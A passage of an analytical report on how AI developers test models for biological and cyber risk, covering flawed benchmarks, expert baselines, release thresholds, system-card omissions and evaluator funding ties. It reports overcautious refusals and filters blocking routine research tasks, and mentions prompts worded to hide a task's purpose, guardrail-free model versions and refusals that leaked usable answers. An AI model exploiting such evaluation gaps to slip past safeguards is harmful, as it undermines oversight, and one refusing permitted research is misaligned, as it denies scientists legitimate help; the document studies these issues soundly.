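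FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions, and the organisers started HLE-Rolling, which they keep revising. Both the question writers and the reviewers were specialists, so haste and the selection rule probably explain more of the errors than ignorance does. But the record isn't enough to fully separate these causes, because an expert in the right subfield might spot a mistake in five minutes that a chemist from a neighbouring one would need an afternoon to find.

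Errors like these make models look weaker than they are. They also lower the scores of human experts who take the same test, so comparisons between models and experts are less distorted. But if a developer had set a fixed threshold of 80% on a test whose errors limited the real maximum score to 71%, no model could cross the threshold by knowing the subject.

### Quiz questions about weapons

A test with an accurate answer key is still of little use if its questions are about the wrong things. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology. Ho and Berg, who analysed eight developers' biology tests for the research group Epoch AI in June 2025, wrote that many of these questions resemble those in a science quiz.

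They suggest that this is because the designers wanted to help researchers develop "unlearning", which removes hazardous knowledge from a model. To check whether unlearning has worked, a researcher needs many questions about hazardous facts, and it doesn't matter much whether those facts would help anyone in a laboratory. But a developer who uses the same questions to estimate danger won't learn whether a model could help someone work out why a culture had died, or even notice that an experiment had failed.

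FutureHouse's ProtocolQA comes closer to laboratory work. It tests whether a model can correct errors that FutureHouse added to published procedures. Ho and Berg object that invented errors may not resemble real ones, and that a malicious user could look up the correct version. A better test might use mistakes that beginners make, which someone would have to collect by watching beginners work.

Developers still use WMDP. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four models on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and on the 40 Cybench hacking challenges. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on the questions (70.5%) but solved the fewest challenges (7). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored lowest (61.4%) but solved the most (11). It sometimes described a solution without carrying it out, which Meta calls a "soft refusal", and might otherwise have solved more.

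A gap of four challenges could be luck, but Llama also got slightly further than the others in a third test, in which Meta supplied the result of any step a model had failed. A developer who relied on the questions alone would have had little idea which model was best at attacking systems.

Factual tests can also cause false alarms. Luca Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) describes a disagreement about models that scored in the top 1% in the Biology Olympiad, a contest for school students. Some people took the scores as a sign that AI could soon teach terrorists to make a deadly flu, and others replied that the models were only repeating what they had read. The uncontrolled classroom exercise at MIT in 2023 was open to a similar objection.

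### OpenAI's tests of o1-preview

Later in 2024, Righetti's *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* examined the tests OpenAI had published for o1-preview. OpenAI had rated the model a medium CBRN risk, meaning it could help experts. A high rating would have meant it could also give meaningful help to someone with basic training, and OpenAI had committed not to release such a model without extra safeguards.

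OpenAI argued that the model could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. Its laboratory study with Los Alamos wasn't finished, so OpenAI cited three multiple-choice tests instead. Righetti pointed out that such a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than helping a real novice and the model clearly fails it.

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
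| ProtocolQA | 81% | About 79%, with internet access | The model did not fail |
| Gryphon Scientific's questions on practical knowledge | 69.1% | OpenAI gave no score | Unclear without an expert score |
| Cloning Scenarios, on joining pieces of DNA | 39.4% | 60%, with specialist software | The model did worse, but the task may be harder than helping a novice |

Righetti found the expert score for ProtocolQA, which OpenAI had not reported, in the paper by the test's creators. OpenAI's chart showed a score of 74.5% from a nearly finished version of the model and gave the final score of 81% only in a note. The scores for the other two tests also come from the nearly finished version.

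In discussing the Gryphon questions, Righetti noted that even well-known tests contain many errors. In one widely used set, only 43% of the virology questions had no errors. If Gryphon's questions had similar problems, o1-preview's score of 69% might already have been as good as an expert's. OpenAI later published a consensus score of 80% for experts. If the questions have stayed the same, o1-preview scored below that consensus, although it may have matched a typical individual expert.

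The result on Cloning Scenarios is the most reassuring of the three, but it is imprecise. Righetti found it odd that four of the five reported results were exactly 39.4% on a test with 41 questions. Thirteen correct answers out of 33 would give that figure, so OpenAI may have used only part of the set. Identical scores would then be less surprising, because each question would be worth about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 33 is about 25% to 56%, so the gap to the experts is probably real. But FutureHouse designed the test to measure help with new research by professional biologists, and some weapons require no such research, so a model could fail the test and still be useful to a novice.

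o1-preview nearly matched experts on BioLP-bench, another test available at the time that also asks models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures (36% against about 38%). BioLP-bench's creator replied to Righetti that those experts were graduate students, because money was short, whereas ProtocolQA's were scientists with doctorates. The creator also noted that an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar scores on ProtocolQA (48% and 53%), but that GPT-4o scored more than twice as high on BioLP-bench (17% against 7.1%). The two tests therefore appear to measure rather different things, even though they sound like tests of the same skill.

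Righetti, whose employer had funded ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, argued that nobody, possibly including OpenAI, could tell from these tests whether o1-preview was dangerous, but did not claim that it was. The criticism seems right, at least for the first two tests. Lack of domain knowledge is a poor explanation for this failure, because biologists wrote all three tests and an expert score for ProtocolQA was already published. OpenAI may have overlooked that score, thought it unimportant or preferred not to show it, and the published material doesn't show which.

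OpenAI later added expert baselines and became more cautious. In June 2025, its executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the high level of biological risk (Axios, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* puts GPT-5.6 Sol and the related GPT-5.6 Luna at that level for biology and chemistry. OpenAI no longer has to show that such models are harmless to novices, since it applies the stronger safeguards anyway. These sources do not show whether Righetti's criticism influenced the change.

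### Biologists who had to write code

A weak expert baseline can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that all eight models tested beat the median human expert on SecureBio's three multi-step biology tasks, but the experts' average scores were only 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1.

These experts had doctorates or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They received $200 per task and had up to five hours for each. But they had to write a program to design DNA fragments, which most biologists would do with a dedicated design tool or by hand. Several submitted programs with coding errors. They also worked from an earlier version of the instructions, which gave more hints about method than the version the models received.

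Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may have lowered the experts' scores, and recommend letting future participants use their usual tools. The small number of participants matters less. Twelve people attempted the fragment task, and the 95% interval for their average runs from about 0.07 to 0.59, while the lowest model score, leaving out refusals, was 0.70. Chance alone therefore can't explain the gap, but the unfamiliar way of working might explain part of it. The designers knew how biologists normally work, but they wanted a test that a computer could run and mark.

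The same benchmark also erred in the other direction. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did worse at writing programs for a simulated laboratory robot than for a real one. In the simulation, it could test its program before submitting it but often didn't do so thoroughly. In the laboratory, a human assistant ran each program and pasted any error message back into the conversation, and the model usually corrected the mistake on its next attempt. All three laboratory runs assembled the DNA correctly. Because of this elicitation problem, the simulated score understated what a person and the model could do together.

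### How refusals change a ranking

Refusals can distort a score much more. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results on the fragment task. To count refusals as zero, each model's score on the tasks it answered is multiplied by the share of tasks it answered.

| Model | Share refused | Score with refusals as zero | Rank | Score without refusals | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 0.42 | 6 | 1.00 | 1 |
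| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0.94 | 2 | 0.94 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.66 | 5 | 0.91 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0.76 | 3 | 0.76 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 0.74 | 4 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0.34 | 8 | 0.71 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.35 | 7 | 0.70 | 8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 moves from sixth place to first. When refusals count as zero, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seem no better than the human average of 0.33, although both scored more than twice as high when they answered. A developer who judged ability by the scores that count refusals as zero would be falsely reassured, because anyone who got past the refusals would have a much more capable assistant.

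Leaving out the refusals means assuming that the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. That seems reasonable here, since the versions of the task differ only in details such as the DNA sequence. Without that assumption, Opus 4.6's score could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00.

No formula can help when a model refuses everything. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the whole DNA-screening task, even though its designers had worded the prompt to hide its purpose. In such cases, an evaluator needs a railfree version of the model, meaning one without guardrails. The railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that task.

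It also matters whether the model or a separate filter refused. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and most combinations refused the routine tasks more often. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model processed them, and the model itself refused only 4%. A test of the ordinary public service would therefore have measured the filter more than the model.

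In this case, the safeguard lacks domain knowledge. One routine task called for proteins that bind to a cobra toxin. This resembles work on antivenoms, but the word "toxin" could set off a filter. One hazardous task was to help produce an unnamed protein, and only someone who examined the attached sequence would realise that the protein was toxic. Filters seem to have reacted mostly to wording. However, Wintermute and colleagues accept that some of the routine research could be misused, so a developer might reasonably refuse to help with part of it.

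A high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model is safe. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts written in groups of three that differed only in their level of risk. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The paper measured how well each model told the levels apart using Youden's J, which here is the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J (0.787) but the seventh-highest refusal rate.

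### Tests that every strong model passes

Many of the older tests no longer distinguish between strong models. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on public biology tests. Ho and Berg found that by June 2025, models scored clearly above the experts on most of these tests and close to full marks on many. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common were WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and parts of LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse collection that includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. Only the virology test was still hard for the best models, which have since outscored every virologist who took it.

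Ho and Berg argue that these tests were most informative when models did badly. A model that can't answer textbook questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work, but answering them correctly doesn't show that it could. They found the virology test more informative than the other two because it targets practical knowledge that people rarely write down, but they doubted that a high score on any question set could show how much a model would help an amateur. Many of the remaining evaluations were private, and developers had described them too briefly for outsiders to judge.

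The most sceptical biologists say that the main obstacles to making biological weapons are manual skill and access to a laboratory, which written tests hardly measure. Ho and Berg thought this was a fair criticism of the tests but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk, because some unwritten knowledge can be put into words and many people already have access to a suitable laboratory. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but that the results made this possibility hard to rule out. They therefore largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

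In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic accepts that a quiz isn't enough to assess the risk and that its planning trials are imperfect stand-ins for a real attack. It argues that the possible harm is severe enough to justify precautions when the danger is plausible but unproven.

In Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot from 2024, people with Claude did no better than people with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that unwritten laboratory skill might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested, though it stressed that the group was very small and the tasks basic. Most participants in Hong and colleagues' trial failed its harder tasks, so the pilot's tasks were probably too easy to show how much skill mattered.

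If a developer adds safeguards once its tests can no longer rule out a danger, the timing depends on how hard the tests are. If two developers have equally capable models, the one with easier tests will add them first, and its model may not need them. The other developer may add them too late if its tests require more knowledge than an attacker would need.

### Results with more than one possible cause

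Developers have published too little to make some results interpretable. In August 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o raised novices' scores on a long-answer test about biological threats from 20–30% to 50–70%. A month later, it reported that GPT-4o alone scored about 0% on what seems to have been the same test. Righetti suggests that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking, or that the model did much better with a person guiding it. The model may also have refused to answer, as gpt-oss did on a similar test the following year. If the model refused, or did much better with guidance, the 0% seriously underestimates the danger.

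Faults unrelated to biology can also produce a low score. Meta found that two of its models sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, which a simple marking program would have counted as incorrect. Meta used another language model to extract the intended answers before marking them.

High scores can be misleading if the model was trained on the questions. WMDP and much of LAB-Bench are public, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a near-perfect score comes from memorization. SecureBio adds unique sequences of characters, called canary strings, to its tests to make leaked copies easier to find. When it runs its private tests for a developer, it withholds the answers and reports only overall scores, so that the developer can't train a model to do well on particular questions.

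Evaluators could also use faulty questions to check whether a model has seen a test's answers. If a model gave the official answer to many of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that FutureHouse had found to be wrong, it had probably seen the answer key. But it might instead have picked up the same misconceptions as the question writers, so an evaluator would need to compare its answers with those of a model trained before the exam existed.

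## How expert findings reach the release decision and the public report

When a contractor finds a danger, the developer's staff summarise the finding and compare it with a capability threshold. Senior managers, who may know little about virology or hacking, then decide whether to release the model. Domain knowledge can get lost at each step, and the public usually reads a shorter summary than the managers do.

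### From the expert's report to the chief executive

Suppose a virologist reports that a model would get a novice past one difficult laboratory step, but that its advice on a later step contains an error the novice wouldn't notice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes this kind of expert work optional. Staff first run automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. They put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a "deep dive", which may include expert red teaming or an outside evaluation. Although the framework doesn't require it, OpenAI has commissioned outside biology tests for several recent releases.

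The group may also ask independent experts what they think of the evidence. It sends its recommendation and reasons to the chief executive, or the chief executive's designee, who decides. The framework doesn't require the group to include the experts' own reports. The group may have summarized the virologist's two findings only as mixed expert opinion. The chief executive would then not know that the model's usefulness to a novice depended on a single error, which the next version might not make.

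OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a release. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make a decision without them, though the board can reverse it. Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results, but outside experts have no formal right to object.

According to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in-house specialists write a Risk Report. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, and these two make the decision. They then pass everything, including the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. A staff virologist's objection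 is therefore more likely to reach the company's leadership in its original words.

Anthropic's board and trust receive each Risk Report after its approval. They must approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Risk Reports appear every three to six months, not with each model. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish a separate analysis, but the policy doesn't prescribe the same review steps for that analysis.

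OpenAI has changed who handles findings in each field. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July and given biology and cyber to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said the leaders for each subject all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin worried that no single team now sees all the risks. A lead who specialises in biology may understand a virologist's report better than a general safety team would, but two leads could both miss a risk that spans their fields.

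### The current thresholds

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework containing them as the foundation of its approach. In August, it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic last revised its upper threshold for biology and chemistry in May 2026.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
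|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model can replace the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop and use a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse |

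OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model at the High level, and must halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections at the lower threshold and extend them to more uses at the higher one. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but since February 2026 it has not committed to following them on its own.

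Neither company has a nuclear threshold. OpenAI says nuclear weapons development can't be fully studied outside a classified setting, so it treats the subject as an area for research.

Only a specialist can judge whether a model's help is "meaningful" or "significant", and the answer depends on what the model is compared with. A virologist who compares it with today's search engines and downloadable models will probably find less uplift than one who compares it with the tools of 2021, as OpenAI's definition requires. Anthropic's upper threshold is hard to assess for a different reason. It concerns whether a model could replace a kind of specialist of whom, the company suggests, there may be only hundreds in the world, and those specialists are also the people best qualified to judge.

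### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could stay at the basic level, ASL-2, only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Claude Sonnet 3.7 met this condition, but Anthropic started preparing the stricter ASL-3 protections because it expected later models to come closer to the thresholds, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains.

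In May 2025, after tests that included a planning trial with novices, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for CBRN weapons. It released the model under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed these protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model didn't.

The new measures included classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related content, as well as payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic also applied more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. It designed the measures to prevent sustained help with a weapons project, not to stop a user from learning one commonly available fact.

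The early preparation probably made the decision easier. A company with no safeguards ready would have had to delay its launch over an ambiguous result, so it would have had a strong reason to interpret the result as reassuring.

The "cannot rule out" standard reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring the developer to show that a model is safe. An inconclusive trial, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, would not show this, so it would lead to safeguards. If critics had to prove that the model was dangerous, the same trial would leave it unrestricted.

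A simple calculation shows why a developer might accept this burden. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *c* the cost of the safeguards and *L* the loss they would prevent if it is. The safeguards are worth having when

*pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*.

If the loss would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards (an invented ratio), the developer should add them whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. An expert who says the model is "probably not" dangerous has given a reason to add them, because "probably not" can still mean a probability above 2%. A manager who shortens "probably not" to "no" in a summary changes the decision. Neither company's policy states what probability would be low enough.

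OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it classified ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. A month earlier, it had described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached that threshold.

A year later, the precaution had become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI is "treating" its model for life scientists as High, but also that the model's test results met the High threshold. Readers can't easily tell whether OpenAI chose the High rating as a precaution or because of the results. The advisory group approved a different set of safeguards for this model. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and did not block unsafe answers in real time, relying mainly on vetting the organisations that use it.

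*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, describes the 2025 framework as clearly better than the previous one but "underspecified", partly because it gives little detail on how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. That criticism applies to this release too, since outsiders have no stated standard for judging the group's approval.

### Evidence that moves a model up or down

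OpenAI has moved one model from "cannot rule out" to a firm cyber classification. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke into a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company classified the model as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later with stronger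 safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI settled the question in less than four weeks because it could run the attacks and see whether they worked. Nobody can safely test the upper biological thresholds by asking a model to create a new pathogen, so evaluators have to combine weaker evidence, such as predictions of unpublished experiments, tests of individual design steps, and the opinions of specialists who have used the model without safeguards.

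A developer could justify moving a model to a lower risk level if the model failed a test clearly easier than helping a real attacker, even when skilled testers used a version that doesn't refuse. A large laboratory trial that ruled out any important benefit to novices could also justify the move. But a developer that has already added safeguards has little reason to pay for such a trial, and much of the burden of the restrictions falls on legitimate researchers. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

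### What model reports leave out

The public mostly learns about these decisions from model reports, also called system cards, which developers publish alongside new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts before proposing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological question sets. Its 28 criteria include how many questions a test had, who graded the answers, which safeguards were active, how human experts scored and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a poor test could score well if the developer described it fully.

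In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, which all predated STREAM, partly because they were among the most detailed. Two analysts separately assessed most tests, then the whole team settled their disagreements. The companies could comment before the results were final.

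At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria, including eight in full. The totals for individual tests were lower. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for its long-answer questions on biological threats. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Google models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is biased in Gemini's favor, however, because the experts had to select every correct statement while the model had to pick only one.

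OpenAI tested o3 in the same easier format, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. A reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. In the harder format, SecureBio found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of how testers got the best performance from the model, or the conditions under which the developer would accept that its conclusion was wrong. Without an example, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's 33 private questions on biological weapons tested factual recall or the ability to plan.

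OpenAI's reporting has since improved in some respects. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 report states what score would be a concern for two of its six biology tests. In one of these two, the model has to pick which one of five similar proteins binds to a target. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and OpenAI sets the level of concern at 50%, reasoning that errors accumulate over a long project.

A biologist can dispute the figure because OpenAI published it. Someone who tested the five proteins in random order would need an average of three laboratory tests to find the right one. If they first tested the protein chosen by a model that is right half the time, the average would fall to 2.25. Whether that reduction matters depends on how long each test takes and how much it costs, which a specialist can judge better than a manager. The report doesn't state whether OpenAI chose the 50% mark before seeing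 the results, which STREAM recommends disclosing.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists four new biology tests and drops the two for which OpenAI had stated these levels. The new tests may measure the danger better, but they make it harder to compare successive models. Nobody seems to have published a STREAM assessment of the 2026 reports, so it is unclear whether reporting has improved across the industry.

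### Danger or convenience

Developers have good reason to withhold questions that name dangerous organisms, answers that would advance a weapons project, and working jailbreaks. They may also keep harmless questions private so that future models aren't trained on them. But publishing one question out of 33 would do little harm, and a developer can remove the hazardous words from it, as OpenAI has done.

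Publishing the number of questions, the experts' average score or the margin of error does not help an attacker. Ho and Berg doubted that the danger of disclosure explained all the gaps they found in 2025, because companies also left out harmless facts such as who had done the red teaming. As far as they knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said whether they had tested their models for biological risk.

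Readers can also compare reports to check whether a company had a safety reason to leave something out. Google published margins of error for its virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic published human scores for theirs. A company that omits either can't easily argue that the information is too dangerous to release. The omission may still be an oversight, since staff often write these reports in a hurry before a launch.

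For details that really are hazardous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers would not see the details but would know that someone outside the company had seen them.

Anthropic's current policy requires it to disclose every redaction in a Risk Report. It must also aim to give a brief reason, which may be public safety, the law, privacy or trade secrets. OpenAI's framework lets it redact or summarise results to protect safety or intellectual property, but doesn't require it to say which reason applies. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Report and can object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted report.

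Outside reviewers can also judge whether Anthropic's redactions are justified. The policy requires a review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, or when the trust requests one. If a model had crossed only the biological thresholds, a heavily redacted biology section would not trigger a review unless the trust requested it.

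## Who pays the evaluators, and what other ties they have

A developer usually chooses who tests its model and often pays for the work. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who need steady demand from developers therefore have a reason to produce favourable assessments.

Financial ties can affect a report even when the evaluators are honest. Two biologists may disagree about whether a model's help is "limited" or "meaningful", and one with a contract to renew might unknowingly favor the milder word. The choice matters because developers' capability thresholds depend on such words.

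An evaluator may also sell other services to the developer, take donations from an organisation that owns part of the developer, or employ people who own shares in the developer or have friends there.

### Fees and free computing

OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, either in money or as credits for using its models. Some decline it on principle. SecureBio discloses in each public report whether it received funding. OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 evaluation.

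OpenAI and SecureBio both promise fees that don't depend on the results, but an evaluator paid this way could still lose future work by writing a harsh report. If a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 for each of four tests a year, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 70% (all invented figures), that report would reduce the evaluator's expected income over the following year by $400,000.

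Such a loss would matter most to a small organisation. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that many evaluators are small enough to become dependent on one company. They add that research on financial auditing has found that such incentives bias auditors' findings towards what managers want.

Some evaluators, such as METR, accept no funding from AI companies. But METR uses "significant free tokens", the units of text that developers charge for. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's could be worth millions of dollars.

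The objection to free tokens is weaker when an evaluator uses them to test a model, since it has to run the model to do that. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and it would otherwise have to buy those tokens. It could publish the value of the tokens it uses for each purpose.

### Accenture, Anthropic's customer and evaluator

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside the company to red-team its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

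Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The evaluation money alone is unlikely to sway a company of Accenture's size. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture's consulting business is a bigger worry, because if its evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe to use in a company's systems, their colleagues would find it harder to sell Claude to clients.

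Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the December deal. That partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Claude, but it also means a business partner of OpenAI will have staff inside Anthropic.

On the day of the September announcement, a group of research organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. It says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, a condition Accenture doesn't seem to meet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture could meet that condition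 more easily because it is so large.

Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. After Enron collapsed, the United States barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, but AI evaluators have no equivalent rule.

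Stanciuc reports that Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better, but that it would pay Accenture directly because neither source exists yet. The lack of other funding does not explain why Anthropic chose a business partner. Anthropic's reason for choosing Accenture is that the firm knows how companies use AI in practice. That experience is probably more useful for testing agents in office software than for judging advice about viruses, and Anthropic also uses SecureBio as an evaluator.

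### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

One division of SecureBio tests OpenAI's models. In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation gave $17.2 million to another, the detection division, which is building an early-warning system for outbreaks. The detection division sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, so it can notice a pathogen nobody was looking for.

The foundation is separate from the company that sells ChatGPT, but its endowment is a stake of about a quarter of that company, and the two boards are almost identical. A damaging report on an OpenAI model could therefore reduce the wealth of an organisation that SecureBio hopes will fund it again.

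SecureBio's two divisions have separate leaders and budgets. Under the terms of the grant, SecureBio can't spend any of the money on AI work, and it keeps the money in a separate account. Detection staff don't see the AI division's reports before publication. SecureBio has a written conflict-of-interest policy, under which it discloses funding and other relevant conflicts. Before making the grant, the foundation asked to review SecureBio's policies to make sure they were strong enough.

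Jeff Kaufman, who leads SecureBio's detection division, defends the grant by pointing to April 2026, when SecureBio was testing GPT-5.5. The foundation had given encouraging signals about the grant for months but hadn't decided whether to award it. The AI division's leaders knew this and still published their concerns about the model, including that some of its refusals contained usable answers. Kaufman also argues that OpenAI's payment for the evaluation was a closer tie than a grant to a different division. He has promised to object publicly, and resign if necessary, if anyone uses the grant to pressure the AI division.

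The April report is good evidence that SecureBio did not suppress its main findings. Kaufman worries more that evaluators might gradually become more generous without anyone asking them to. The report is weaker evidence against that, because no one knows how it would have read if no grant had been pending. Statistical comparison is unlikely to settle the question soon. If an unbiased evaluator raised a serious concern in 60% of its reports and a biased one in 40%, telling them apart reliably would take about 94 reports from each, by the formula used for uplift trials.

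One critic told Kaufman that the grant could give OpenAI licence to develop more dangerous biological capabilities, and that SecureBio should press for a slowdown instead. Kaufman replied that commercial competition already pushes OpenAI to move fast and that one grant would hardly change this, especially because early detection prevents only part of the harm from an attack. But Kaufman conceded that the largest concern was that OpenAI might point to the grant to deflect pressure for more costly precautions.

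The critic also argued that OpenAI would have shown more respect for SecureBio's independence by funding it for several years. SecureBio had asked for only one year, which Kaufman accepts may have been a mistake. The criticism seems right, because an organisation that must reapply within a year has more to lose from offending its donor than one already funded for several years.

Kaufman says that turning down the grant would have delayed the detection work by about six months. It would have been much harder to refuse all money connected to AI developers, which Kaufman takes to include donations from Anthropic employees and grants from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Without any of this money, the division would probably have had to shrink drastically or do work it considered less valuable.

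### METR's friends, donors and former employers

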